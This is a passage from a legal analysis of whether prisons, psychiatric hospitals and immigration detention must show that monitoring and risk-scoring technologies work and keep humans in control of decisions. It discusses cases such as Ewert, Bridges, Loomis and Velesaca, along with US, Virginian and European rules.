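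That conclusion leaves open whether Oxevision works. Self-harm on a single ward is infrequent, so a small study could easily miss a real benefit. But when a hospital puts a camera in a patient's bedroom, the loss of privacy is immediate and certain while the benefit is unproven, so it would be reasonable to ask the hospital to take part in a proper trial.

The best-tested of the three devices is the ankle bracelet that detects alcohol leaving the body through the skin. Alcohol Monitoring Systems (AMS) makes the leading American version, SCRAM. In a 2007 evaluation for the US government's road safety agency, Marques and McKnight had 22 volunteers wear detectors while drinking known amounts and amounts they chose themselves, and compared the readings with breath tests. SCRAM correctly registered about 57% of the episodes in which breath alcohol reached 0.02%, a quarter of the usual American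 driving limit. That was an early model, and heavier drinking is easier to detect. Still, the test shows that a device whose alerts courts trust may miss a good deal of drinking. Even if a court has evidence that alerts are reliable, it needs separate evidence of how often the device misses drinking before it treats the absence of an alert as proof of sobriety.

### Jeffrey Ewert and the five tests

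In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada came closer than any other court has to requiring this sort of evidence from a prison service. Jeffrey Ewert, who identifies as Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, was serving two life sentences and had spent more than 30 years in federal custody. He challenged five psychological and statistical tools that the prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Their developers had built and tested them on mostly non-Indigenous people, and no research had confirmed their validity for Indigenous prisoners. As Matychuk explains in *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success*, the scores can affect a prisoner's security classification, parole hearings and eligibility for escorted absences.

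Ewert's successful claim rested on the Corrections and Conditional Release Act, which requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about an offender is as accurate as possible. Seven of the nine judges held that a test score counts as information under the Act. They pointed out that officials value such tests because science can validate them. They also noted that a test that underestimates risk endangers the public, so accuracy serves the prison service's purposes as well as the prisoner's.

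The other two judges, Malcolm Rowe and Suzanne Côté, read the duty as one of good record-keeping. They thought the service had to record a prisoner's score correctly and keep it up to date, but didn't have to investigate whether the test itself was accurate. A prisoner who objected to the use of a test could file a grievance and then seek judicial review. The majority also wanted to know whether the score described the prisoner accurately.

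The majority then found that the service had broken its duty. The service had known for years of concerns that the tools might be culturally biased, and it could feasibly have researched them, but it did no such research and kept using the tools. The Supreme Court of Canada said that the law requires reasonable steps, not every possible step, and that what is reasonable depends on the context. The Act also directs the service to respond to the particular needs of Indigenous prisoners, which made its inaction harder to excuse. A prison that adopted a new tool with no known problems or history of complaints might meet the duty by doing less.

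Ewert's constitutional claims failed. Under section 7 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which protects liberty and security of the person, he had to show that using the tools on Indigenous prisoners had no rational connection to the government's objective. This required evidence that the tools behaved so differently with Indigenous prisoners that their results were completely unrelated to that objective, and there was none. His equality claim under section 15 failed because the evidence did not show that the tools overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners or led to harsher treatment of them.

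Ewert won under the statute because the service had to produce the evidence and had not done the studies. He lost under the Charter because he had to prove that the tools misjudged him, which he could not do without those studies. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2018), a summary for the public, says that prison authorities must show that such tools are effective for Indigenous inmates. This fairly describes the statutory ruling, but a prisoner in a country without a similar statute would have only the claims that Ewert lost.

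He won only a declaration that the service had failed in its duty, which the court issued partly because the internal grievance procedure had not helped him. The court did not find that any of his scores was wrong.

### Bias that nobody had checked for

The English Court of Appeal reached a comparable result on different grounds in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020). Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, objected to the force's use of live facial recognition in public places in Cardiff to compare the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. Among other findings, the court held that the force had breached the public sector equality duty because it had never satisfied itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable bias. The duty is a statutory obligation to consider how a policy may affect people of different races and sexes.

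In Bridges, the court ruled that the police force had failed in its duty by not finding out whether the software was biased, even though there was no clear evidence that it was. The supplier's wish to keep the training data confidential was no excuse, because the duty belonged to the police, who could have bought a product from a more forthcoming supplier. The judges were also unpersuaded that it was enough for an officer to look at each match before anyone was stopped, partly because people make mistakes about faces too.

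The same equality duty binds British prisons and public hospitals. It would require a hospital, for example, to ask whether a bedroom camera reads pulses equally well in patients with light and dark skin. But the duty is only to inquire and to take the answer seriously, so a hospital that commissioned a good test, found a small disparity and gave sensible reasons for going ahead might well have complied. Together, Ewert and Bridges establish that an authority may have to investigate its tools before relying on them, but neither case sets a minimum level of performance.

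### The wrong Dennis Teague

The American cases that Brobst cites are less demanding, and they support her argument less well than her footnotes suggest. *Teague v. Schimel* (2017), decided by the Supreme Court of Wisconsin, concerned a database of criminal histories covering almost 1.5 million people. The state's Department of Justice linked each record to a fingerprint, but the public could also search by name and date of birth, and people outside law enforcement made more than 900,000 such searches a year. An algorithm scored how closely the details matched each record. If the score was low, the department replied that it had no record. If it was high, the system sent the record automatically. If it was in between, one of 19 employees decided.

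Dennis Teague had no criminal history. According to Teague, a cousin had stolen his identity, and the cousin's record listed Teague's name as an alias. Anyone who searched for Teague received the cousin's record, even though the date of birth listed with the alias was not Teague's.

The department insisted that it had given a correct answer, since people were asking whether any record matched the details they had entered. Justice Daniel Kelly replied that an employer or landlord who pays for a background check wants to know whether a particular person has a criminal history. The record was true of the cousin but became false when the department supplied it in answer to a question about Teague. The system ran reliably and matched names much as its designers intended, so it worked by the department's definition, but it did not do what people used it for.

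Human involvement did not solve the problem either. The department had checked Teague's fingerprints, established that he was not the man in the record and given him a letter confirming this, as it had for more than 400 other people. It still kept sending out the cousin's record without the letter. If the cousin acquired a new entry, the letter would go out of date, and Teague might learn of it only when he lost a job or a flat. Everyone concerned knew about the error, but no procedure allowed Teague to stop it.

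The problem in this case was the name search, which the department advertised as quicker, cheaper and easier. The fingerprints were dependable, although Brobst cites the case as criticism of the state's "fingerprint database procedures". The decision is also a weak precedent because it has no majority opinion. The Wisconsin Law Journal (2017) counted three opinions, each supported by two justices, and a dissent. Six justices agreed that something was seriously wrong with the system but, as the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW scolds DOJ for releasing erroneous criminal history reports* (2017) explains, they could not agree on what to do for Teague and others like him. Kelly thought the state's records law required the department only to correct errors it had already made, so he went on to the constitutional claim. Justice Michael Gableman thought the same law required the department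 to stop repeating an error it knew about, and he would not have addressed the constitutional claim.

The six justices were swayed by an identifiable error that the department kept repeating after admitting it. A prisoner whose risk score is wrong can rarely show the error, because no fingerprint can prove that he would not have attacked anyone.

### A bracelet and its witness

In Brobst's other example, Russell Buell pleaded guilty in California to his fourth drink-driving offence. The court suspended part of his sentence on condition that he drink no alcohol, and the probation department fitted him with an AMS bracelet. Less than three weeks later, the company reported that he had drunk alcohol overnight and tampered with the device, and he ended up back in jail.

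The only witness at the hearing was the probation department's case manager, who had ten weeks' training, mostly on how such devices work. She said the bracelet had recorded a large rise in alcohol along with signs of tampering. Buell's lawyer asked about several smaller spikes on earlier days, which AMS had not reported as drinking. She replied that she could testify only to what AMS had confirmed. When he asked how AMS analysed the data, she answered, "I don't know the science behind it." The judge ended Buell's supervision and sent him to jail for the remaining 161 days.

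In *People v. Buell* (2017), the California Court of Appeal upheld the decision. The result was reasonable on the evidence, because the reported spike was two and a half times as high as any other and coincided with the apparent tampering. The prosecution had to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities, since a hearing of this kind is not a criminal trial. Buell offered nothing to contradict the bracelet's data.

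California applies a special test to evidence from new scientific techniques, under which an expert usually has to establish that the method is reliable and that the operator followed correct procedures. Buell argued that his lawyer should have invoked this test. The California Court of Appeal thought that would have been futile, since courts in New York, Indiana and South Dakota had already accepted the technology. The court relied on the case manager for evidence that this particular bracelet worked. The case manager had testified that it was fitted correctly because it would otherwise have given no readings. This testimony is evidence that the bracelet was running, but it has little bearing on whether the readings were accurate.

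She had also testified that a false reading of alcohol consumption was impossible. The New York decision that the judges cited in support reported studies showing only that such devices *generally* do not register false positives. The South Dakota decision explained that cleaning products and similar sources of alcohol produce a different curve from drinking, but someone competent has to read the curve to tell them apart. In Buell's case, the person who read it worked for AMS and did not testify.

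Relying on precedent saves courts from hearing the same experts in every case, which is a good reason to do it when a technique is mature and stable. The practice is riskier when a product's maker can alter it. The appeal judges noted that the bracelet was in use in 46 states, but that is evidence of its sales rather than of whether it works. A ruling about the 2009 version of a device, or of the software that interprets its data, is little evidence about the version someone wears eight years later. Once enough courts have cited one another, a defendant may struggle to persuade any of them to reexamine the technology.

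In some other cases the company has sent its own witness. The prosecution called an AMS employee in a case about two alerts from September 2018, according to a decision published by the New York State Unified Court System. Such a witness can presumably explain how the company reads its graphs, but has an obvious interest in defending the product. A contributor to AAFS (2020), the annual conference of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences, complained that marketing claims and slanted testimony have distorted what courts hear about the bracelet's limitations. This is one critic's opinion in a short abstract. But the remedy it suggests is a defence expert with access to the raw data and the company's method, which would help even if the company's witnesses were scrupulous.

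### What a rational connection requires

Buell at least had a hearing about his own reading. A prisoner who challenges the installation of a system can rely only on *Turner*'s requirement of a rational connection. The prisoner also has the burden of proving a prison regulation invalid, as the US Supreme Court confirmed in *Overton v. Bazzetta* (2003).

In statistical terms, a rational connection is very easy to achieve. In the example of the 1,000 residents, 85% of alerts are false, but a flagged resident is still about 76 times as likely as the average resident to be harming himself. No judge would call that irrational. A far worse system might catch only 20% of real cases and wrongly flag 10% of everyone else. On the same night it would produce about 100 false alerts and, on average, less than half of a true one. Yet a flagged resident would still be at about twice the average risk, which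 a prison could present as a logical connection. Strictly, the connection disappears only if the system flags people in danger no more often than everyone else, which is no better than choosing residents at random.

Under *Turner*, a prison that gave a court no reason to believe its software works could lose, as Missouri did over its marriage rule. But the supplier's brochure may be enough, given how little the Court required to uphold the rule on letters. Ewert's Charter claim was judged by a test worded almost identically, and it failed for lack of evidence, which only the prison service was well placed to collect.

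Air travellers get more protection than prisoners. Brobst quotes a federal appeals court's rule that an airport search must be no more extensive or intensive than necessary, in the light of current technology, to detect weapons or explosives. Passengers must also be able to avoid the search by not flying. It seems perverse to require a closer fit between a machine and its purpose for people who can avoid it than for people who can't. The difference exists because courts defer to prison officials. The case for deference is weakest here, because whether a sensor detects suicide attempts is a question of measurement, not of how to keep order on a wing.

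Brobst writes that the state has the burden of proving it has considered the available technologies and approaches. She supports this by comparison to a case in which the government wanted a company's help with wiretapping, so her claim is better read as a proposal than as a statement of prison law.

The Eighth Amendment fills only part of this gap. If officials know that a sensor misses most suicide attempts and still rely on it alone to monitor prisoners, a court could find deliberate indifference. But under *Farmer* an official is liable only for a risk he knew about. A warden who tests the sensor and gets bad results must therefore act on them, while one who never tests it can more easily plead ignorance, at least until a death or two makes the risk obvious. American law thus gives a cautious administrator some reason not to test, whereas the Canadian statute and the British equality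 duty make the failure to test a breach in itself. The Canadian and British approach is better suited to equipment whose faults only show up in testing.

### Usefulness as a separate score

If courts or institutions did start to ask for evidence that a technology works, they would need a way to weigh it against the harm the technology does. SURVEILLE, a research project that the European Union funded from 2012 to 2015, tried to provide one. *Matrix of Surveillance Technologies* (Guelke, Sorell and colleagues, 2013) assessed 19 uses of 14 technologies in an invented police investigation of serious crime. It gave each use a "usability" score from 0 to 10, scores of up to 16 for intrusion into particular legal rights, and a colour for moral risk (green for moderate, amber for intermediate and red for severe). Keeping these assessments separate stops a supplier from using evidence that a device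 is useful to claim that it is lawful, or from presenting a lawful device as harmless.

Four of their results show how usefulness can affect legality.

| Use | Usability (0–10) | Intrusion on data protection (up to 16) | Intrusion on privacy (up to 16) | Conclusion for that scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body scanner that shows a generic figure | 6 | 0 | 3 | Justified |
| Listening device in a suspect's vehicle | 8 | 8 | 6–12 | Highly suspect, even with a judge's approval |
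| Listening device in a suspect's prison cell | 5 | 8 | 4–8 | Impermissible |
| Listening device in a suspect's home | 8 | 16 | 16 | Impermissible |

Guelke and colleagues ruled out the bug in the home because it was too intrusive, however useful it might be. The bug in the prison cell was no more intrusive than the one in the vehicle, and probably invaded privacy less, but they ruled it out because they expected too little benefit from it. If one accepts the scores, a measure can be unlawful solely because it is ineffective. Brobst's principle depends on that claim, which *Turner* very nearly rejects.

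In *Synthesis report from WP4, merging the ethics and law analysis*, Scheinin and Sorell (2015) explain how to use the scores to judge whether a surveillance measure is legally proportionate. The assessor compares the usability score, which represents how far the surveillance contributes to a legitimate aim, with the score for intrusion. Some methods are so intrusive that no usability score can justify them. In his lecture slides *Surveillance Technologies*, Sorell instead tells the assessor to multiply the two scores. Comparison makes more sense, because usefulness and intrusion both raise the product. Counting a high product against a technology penalises it for being useful, while counting it in the technology's favour rewards intrusion.

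The usability score adds up ten marks of 0 or 1, and only three of them concern whether the technology works, fewer than the score's place in the argument suggests. These are "delivery" (whether the equipment yields a useful result when used correctly), "simplicity" (whether it is easy to operate) and "sensitivity" (whether its output is accurate and clear). Of the other seven marks, three concern cost, three built-in privacy protection and one general excellence. In principle, a cheap device with good privacy protection that never detected anything could score six out of ten, the same as the body scanner. The marks for cost also conflict with human control, because a technology loses one if it takes three or more people to operate.

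The marking of sensitivity is more instructive than the total. Guelke and colleagues award the marks for delivery and simplicity if success can reasonably be expected, even without a record of it, but they award the mark for sensitivity only if there is evidence that the output is precise and accurate. Like the Canadian majority, they put the burden on whoever wants to use the device. A prison or hospital could adopt this rule without the rest of the scheme and make it a condition instead of a tenth of the total. Staff could then treat the device's alerts only as a reason to go and look until someone independent has measured how often it is wrong for people like those it will monitor.

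## Does United States law require that a person decide?

No general rule of American law requires a person to make every decision that restricts someone in a state institution. The U.S. Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software alone could order a patient's restraint or punish a prisoner. In the 1970s and 1980s, the Court described how officials must reach some of these decisions, but it assumed that the officials would be people. Whether a fully automated decision could satisfy those rulings is therefore largely a matter of inference. Legislatures have begun to write explicit rules, but these cover only some institutions.

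### Professional judgment in state hospitals

In 1974 a Pennsylvania court committed Nicholas Romeo, a man with a profound intellectual disability, to Pennhurst State School and Hospital. His father had died, and his mother could no longer cope with his violence. She later alleged that he was injured there at least 63 times in a little over two years. While he was in the infirmary with a broken arm, a doctor ordered staff to restrain him for part of each day to protect him and the other patients, some of whom were in traction.

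Nicholas Romeo's mother sued the administrators of the state institution where he was committed. In *Youngberg v. Romeo* (1982), Justice Lewis Powell wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that people whom a state has committed keep a constitutional interest in reasonable safety, in freedom from unreasonable restraint, and in whatever training those two interests reasonably require. The federal appeals court had wanted hospitals to show a "compelling necessity" for restraint. Powell thought this too heavy a burden and told judges to check only that "professional judgment in fact was exercised". Judges must presume that a professional's decision is valid, and can impose liability only if it departs so far from accepted practice that it shows the person responsible did not actually base it on professional judgment.

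A hospital that let software lock a patient's door without consulting anyone would probably struggle to meet this test. The opinion doesn't discuss machines, so this is an inference from its wording. The Court defined a professional as "a person competent" to make the particular decision, and said a state may restrain residents only when and to the extent that this is necessary, in professional judgment, for safety or training. If nobody has considered whether the patient needs a locked door, or for how long, a court has no professional's decision to presume valid.

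The hospital's best answer would be that its professionals exercised their judgment in advance. Psychiatrists might have studied the software, chosen the score at which the door locks and set a limit of 30 minutes. Doctors already leave standing instructions for nurses. The U.S. Supreme Court also accepted that employees without formal training will make many day-to-day decisions, including urgent ones, under the supervision of qualified people. The hospital could argue that if an untrained aide may decide under supervision, well-tested software may too.

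Software that locks a door differs from an aide told to lock it during an outburst, partly because the aide may still see that the patient is choking. The comparison also depends on whether clinicians actually supervise the software. A court might accept software if a psychiatrist had chosen the threshold for that particular patient and a nurse received each alert and could open the door at once. It would have much less reason to accept a threshold that the supplier set and no clinician examined.

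The test depends on how a decision was made, so a hospital could fail it even when the software was right. In that respect, *Youngberg* supports treating human control as a separate condition of lawfulness. But Powell deferred to professionals because they are better qualified than judges and juries to make these decisions, and because staff in overcrowded hospitals can't treat every decision as a possible lawsuit. If software became better qualified than the staff, a hospital could use his reasons to argue against applying his test literally.

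### What a disciplinary hearing needs

The U.S. Supreme Court gave prisoners procedural protections in *Wolff v. McDonnell* (1974). Nebraska punished prisoners for serious misconduct by taking away "good time", credit for good behaviour that can bring forward their release. The Court held that the prison must give the prisoner written notice of the charge at least 24 hours before the hearing, and that the factfinders must afterwards provide a written statement of their reasons and the evidence they relied on. The prisoner may also call witnesses and produce documents unless this would endanger safety or correctional goals. The Court refused to add a right to cross-examine accusers or to have a lawyer, because it feared reprisals and longer, more hostile hearings.

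Software could easily send the notice. The statement of reasons is harder to automate, and a risk score alone would surely not be enough. A program can print a list of reasons, but the Court wanted the statement partly because officials are more likely to act fairly if they may have to defend a written record to the public or a judge. The prospect of scrutiny does not affect software, so the requirement would keep this purpose only if some official had to answer for what the program printed.

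In Nebraska, three prison officials held the hearing, and the Court found them impartial enough. Regulations required them to consider the causes of the behaviour, its setting and the prisoner's accountability. The Court never held that the factfinders must be human, because nobody had suggested they could be anything else. But a system that took away good time as soon as it flagged a telephone call would leave the prisoner no hearing where he could produce a witness. To comply with *Wolff*, the prison would have to let him answer the charge before he lost good time, and a person or a system would have to weigh his answer.

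Another part of the ruling could become more important as prisons use more software. The Court said that a prisoner who can't read, or who faces an issue too complex to handle alone, should be able to get help from another prisoner or from staff. If a prison relied on voice-recognition software to accuse a prisoner of making a forbidden call, he would have a good argument for such help, though few officers could explain the software to him.

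Two later Supreme Court decisions limit how far *Wolff* restricts automation. In *Superintendent v. Hill* (1985), the Court held that a prison may take away good time if "some evidence" supports the decision. A software alert might well count as some evidence, so an officer could listen to the prisoner briefly, prefer the alert and sign a short statement of reasons. In *Sandin v. Conner* (1995), the Court largely limited *Wolff*'s protections to punishments that affect the length of a sentence or impose an "atypical and significant hardship" compared with ordinary prison life. A prisoner who loses his telephone account for a week would probably have no constitutional right to a hearing.

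### What Wisconsin let a risk score do

The best-known American ruling on algorithms and punishment concerns sentencing, not life inside an institution. Wisconsin prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses a defendant's file and an interview to estimate the risk of reoffending. COMPAS rates three kinds of risk from one to ten, and Loomis scored as high risk on all three.

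The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender went to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless cited them as factors to consider in sentencing. The judge told Loomis that the COMPAS assessment had identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, the risk assessment, and Loomis's history, including his record under supervision. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

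In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued before the Wisconsin Supreme Court that the use of COMPAS at his sentencing had denied him due process. He said he couldn't check the accuracy of his scores because the tool's maker, Northpointe, kept the method secret. He also said that the scores described groups of offenders instead of him, and that the calculation took account of his sex.

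The justices rejected all three arguments. On accuracy, they said Loomis had seen the same report as the judge and could have pointed to other information that contradicted the scores. They accepted that including sex as a factor made the predictions more accurate, and found no proof that the judge had relied on it. They took the argument about groups more seriously. According to the state's own guidance, a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a poor record under supervision would score medium or high for violence without ever having committed a violent offence. The state expected staff to disagree with such tools in about 10% of cases, and the court expected judges to use their discretion in the same way.

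Justice Ann Walsh Bradley therefore limited what a judge may do with the scores. A judge may consider them when diverting a low-risk offender from prison, assessing whether someone could live safely under supervision in the community, or setting the terms of that supervision. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat them as the determining factor in whether supervision would be safe. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

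The court also required any sentencing report that includes COMPAS scores to list these limits and give five warnings. The method is secret, the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, and some studies have raised the possibility of racial bias. Nobody had completed a validation study for Wisconsin's population, and the tool needs constant monitoring as populations change. Its makers designed it for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

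Some of these limits are hard to tell apart in practice. The judge in La Crosse used the score to help decide that supervising Loomis in the community was too risky, which the court permits. But Loomis went to prison as a result, and judges aren't supposed to use the score to decide that. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let the sentence stand because the trial judge later said he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. A judge can nearly always say this sincerely, since nearly all offenders have something else against them, but no one, including the judge, can check whether it is true.

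Critics thought the court had asked for too little. Freeman (2016), in *Algorithmic Injustice*, argued that the court had failed to protect due process. A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *State v. Loomis* (2017), doubted that written warnings would make judges more sceptical, because the warnings don't explain how strong the criticisms of COMPAS are. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wanted judges to record their reasoning about the tool's strengths and weaknesses. She admitted that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and received few answers.

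Even so, the decision comes close to holding that a person must decide. Bradley wrote that letting COMPAS determine a sentence would raise due process problems, and Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that judges may consider the scores but not "rely" on them. A fully automated sentence would go far beyond either limit. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts. It also gives prisoners little direct help, since Loomis challenged the use of COMPAS only in sentencing. The final warning even suggests that corrections departments, which make many of the decisions that most affect prisoners, are the proper users of the tool.

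### One sentence about Montez Guise

The Iowa courts considered a similar tool but had far less information about it. Montez Guise pleaded guilty to burglary after kicking in his former girlfriend's door, and the prosecutor recommended probation. His 19-page sentencing report contained one sentence about the Iowa Risk Revised, which had indicated that he needed supervision "at an intensive level". The judge mentioned this result, along with Guise's criminal record and his failures on probation and parole, when rejecting the plea agreement and sending him to prison for up to ten years.

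The Iowa Court of Appeals set the sentence aside by five votes to four. The majority found no legislation authorising the tool's use at sentencing, and no evidence explaining what the tool measured, how it produced a score or whether anyone had validated it. The majority was stricter than the Wisconsin court, which allowed a secret method if a warning came with it, because it would not let a sentencing court use a tool that it had no means of evaluating. The dissenters replied that judges have always drawn on almost any information when sentencing, provided the defendant can object to it, and that Guise had not objected.

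The Iowa Supreme Court vacated that ruling in *State of Iowa vs. Montez Javon Lamont Guise* (2018) because Guise had never argued that the tool lacked legislative authority. He had argued that it violated due process, but only on appeal, after telling the trial judge that the court could rely on the report. The justices restored his sentence and left the constitutional question open. They did the same in two other cases that day, according to the American Judges Association's *Iowa Supreme Court Rules (or Doesn't) on Risk Assessments at Sentencing* (2018). Brobst published her article six days later, evidently without time to take account of these decisions.

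Justice Brent Appel agreed that Guise had objected too late but thought his due process argument deserved to be taken seriously. He recalled that the FBI had promoted a method of matching bullets to a particular box for more than a decade before it emerged that the matches meant much less than juries had been led to believe. Iowa's courts already refuse to admit a DNA match without the probability that it arose by chance, and Appel would not accept a risk tool's conclusion on its own either.

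Iowa's judges have continued to use risk assessments. In one appeal, Ryan Allen complained that his assessment counted his unemployment before prison even though he now had a prison job, but the appeals court upheld his sentence (Iowa Judicial Branch, 2025). A judge made the final decision in all these cases, so the dispute was over what information the judge could use. An institution that removed the judge or the officer would first face the question of whether anyone had authorised it to do so.

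### The argument that software may decide

*Regulating by Robot* (Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, 2017) gives the fullest argument that machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past data, can comply with existing constitutional and administrative law even when it makes decisions instead of merely supporting them. The paper is about federal agencies, not prisons in particular.

Coglianese and Lehr first considered the non-delegation doctrine, which limits how far Congress can hand its power to others. Courts apply it leniently and uphold nearly any statute that gives an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Coglianese and Lehr pointed out that machine learning needs a more exact goal, because programmers must express it mathematically. Courts are more suspicious when Congress gives power to private companies, which may use it for their own benefit, but an algorithm has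 no interests of its own.

This seems right about the Constitution, but it leaves two problems for institutions. First, the company that supplies the software does have interests, and if it chooses the threshold for an alert, it has made part of the decision. Second, many statutes give a decision to a particular officer, such as a warden or a hospital's medical director. Whether that officer may pass the decision to software depends on the statute, and a court could hold that the statute doesn't allow this without addressing the non-delegation doctrine. The Iowa appeals judges similarly looked for legislation that authorised the risk tool.

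Coglianese and Lehr based their due process analysis on *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the Supreme Court told judges to weigh three things: the private interest at stake, the risk of error under the existing procedure along with the value of adding safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost. If software makes fewer mistakes than officials and costs less, the last two considerations favour using it. They would not support adding human review if, as Huq suspected, reviewers mostly make the results worse.

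The argument is strong where an agency has measured the errors, as a benefits office that decides thousands of similar claims could, but few prisons or hospitals have done so. The balance also depends on the private interest, which is very great for someone facing restraint or more time in prison. *Mathews* is a test of procedure, so it governs how carefully a hospital must decide. *Youngberg* separately requires the hospital to exercise professional judgment when it restrains a patient, and a lower error rate does not by itself meet that requirement.

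### A tool that stopped recommending release

Since 2013, U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers have used a computer program when deciding whether to detain someone during an immigration case. The officer asks dozens of questions, which can take half an hour or more. According to *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*, a lawsuit over access to ICE's records, the program then makes a recommendation, which the officer can accept or override.

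In 2020, detainees in New York challenged the program's use in *Velesaca v. Decker*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. They alleged that the program could at first recommend release without payment, release on bond, detention without bond, or referral to a supervisor. According to the complaint, ICE began changing the program in 2015 so that it could no longer recommend bond, and in mid-2017 removed its ability to recommend release without payment, leaving detention as the only substantive recommendation. An ICE spokesman had already confirmed the removal of the "release" recommendation but said that staff could override the program.

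The detainees' lawyers replied that the New York office hardly ever did so. In the complaint, the ACLU's New York affiliate alleged that the office treated a recommendation to detain as effectively binding, and that supervisors almost always ordered detention in the cases referred to them. The lawyers argued that federal law requires ICE to judge whether each person is likely to flee or to endanger anyone. The lead lawyer says in the ACLU's *NYCLU Lawsuit* that the agency can't outsource that duty. In 2020 the court granted a preliminary injunction against the office's practice, based on the detainees' likely success. It did not issue a final judgment on every allegation about the software at that stage.

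An officer was involved in each of these decisions, so merely requiring a human decision-maker would not have prevented the problem. If the allegations are right, the program also gave that officer no information. A recommendation is evidence about a person only if a different person might have received a different one. Once the program could recommend only detention or referral, its recommendation to detain reflected ICE's choice of outcomes at least as much as the detainee's answers.

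Automation alone was not to blame. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention*, a study of released government records, found that the program was meant to discourage officers from detaining low-risk immigrants, but that officers subjected them to blanket detention anyway. An honest version of the program could have protected detainees from officers who wanted to detain everyone, because each override would have left a record. The lawsuit did not settle the matter either. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE's 'No Release Policy' Is Back In Effect* (2025) reports a claim by the detainees' lawyers that between January 2024 and February 2025 the New York office released one person and offered bond to nobody. The lawyers put the detention rate at 99.8%, which implies about 500 people in all.

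### The rules that legislatures and agencies have written

Virginia has the most direct rule. A 2025 statute allows criminal justice agencies to use AI tools but requires people to make the decisions about pretrial detention, prosecution, sentencing, probation, parole, correctional supervision and rehabilitation. Defendants and prisoners may raise any objection the law otherwise permits to a tool's recommendation. The statute applies in the state's prisons and jails as well as its courts. An automated parole refusal would clearly break the rule. It is less clear whether "correctional supervision" includes small, immediate measures such as locking a door or suspending a telephone account. The statute also sets no standard for how closely the person must examine the tool's recommendation.

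In 2024 New York's legislature passed a bill that would have gone further, barring state agencies from using automated systems in decisions about people's rights, benefits or safety without continuing human review. That wording could have covered prisons and state psychiatric hospitals. The governor signed the bill that December, but amendments the following year reduced it largely to requiring disclosure of automated tools used in state employment and an inventory of the state's AI systems. The amended law does little for prisoners, except perhaps give them a clearer idea of which systems exist.

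Federal institutions follow M-25-21, a memorandum the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It applies stricter rules to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, binding or otherwise significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who operate it, provide suitable human oversight and give affected people a way to appeal. They had a year to comply, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements.

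The memorandum covers federal prisons, run by the Justice Department, and immigration detention, run by the Department of Homeland Security. ICE's detention program seems to fit the definition of high-impact AI if officers still treat its recommendations as binding. But oversight is broader than decision-making, so an agency might satisfy the memorandum by having staff monitor a system and step in when it goes wrong, even if no one considers each case before the system acts. The memorandum is also an instruction from one part of the executive branch to the rest, so a prisoner probably could not sue to enforce it.

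None of these rules applies when a state psychiatric hospital in Virginia restrains a civilly committed patient. The criminal justice statute doesn't apply, and the federal memorandum binds only federal agencies. If software locked a patient in a bedroom there, the patient would have to rely on *Youngberg* and persuade a judge that choosing the software was not the same as exercising judgment about the patient.

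## What do European and other legal systems require?

European Union law has a general rule, which American law lacks, that software may not make a serious decision about a person on its own unless one of a few exceptions applies. The rule covers hospitals and, in a slightly different form, prisons. But national parliaments can authorise exceptions, and the rule doesn't specify how much a person has to do before a decision no longer counts as automated. The European text that deals most directly with prisons comes from an organisation other than the EU and is not binding.

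### Advice from the Council of Europe

The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2024)5* (2024) sets out when people should be involved in the use of AI by prison and probation services. If a decision based on AI affects someone's human rights, there should be a procedure for human review and an effective way to complain. Electronic monitoring that uses AI should be under regular human control. Software may alert staff when an offender breaks a condition, but professionals remain responsible for what happens next. The strictest rule is that suitable professionals should make any decision that follows from a risk assessment, and no prison should automate such a decision.

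These rules require different amounts of human control. A right to human review allows a machine to decide first. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to Recommendation CM/Rec(2024)XX* (2024), a draft commentary on the recommendation, confirms that the review rule covers AI that replaces human decisions as well as AI that assists them. So a prison could perhaps let software suspend a telephone account, as long as an officer then reviewed the suspension properly. It could not let software move a prisoner to a stricter wing because of a risk score, even for one night.

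The recommendation also says that AI should assist prison staff, not replace them, and should not displace face-to-face contact or medical care. This contact is similar to the company that Brobst wants residents to have. The recommendation treats contact separately from human control, so a prison that kept full control of its machines but dismissed half its officers would still go against it. The draft commentary accepts that software may take over repetitive work such as opening and closing doors, provided that staff spend the time saved with prisoners. It does not accept a staff shortage as a reason to replace human contact.

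Brobst's other requirement, that the technology must work, also has a counterpart. Every use of AI, not only for security, must be strictly necessary, and the kind and intensity of use should match the purpose and the expected results. The AI's methods should be scientifically validated, its data should represent the people it will affect, and independent evaluators should check its performance regularly. Authorities should budget for this from the start. Brobst derives human control from the need for the technology to work, but the drafters listed the two as separate principles, so a prison that proved its software accurate would still have to provide for human review.

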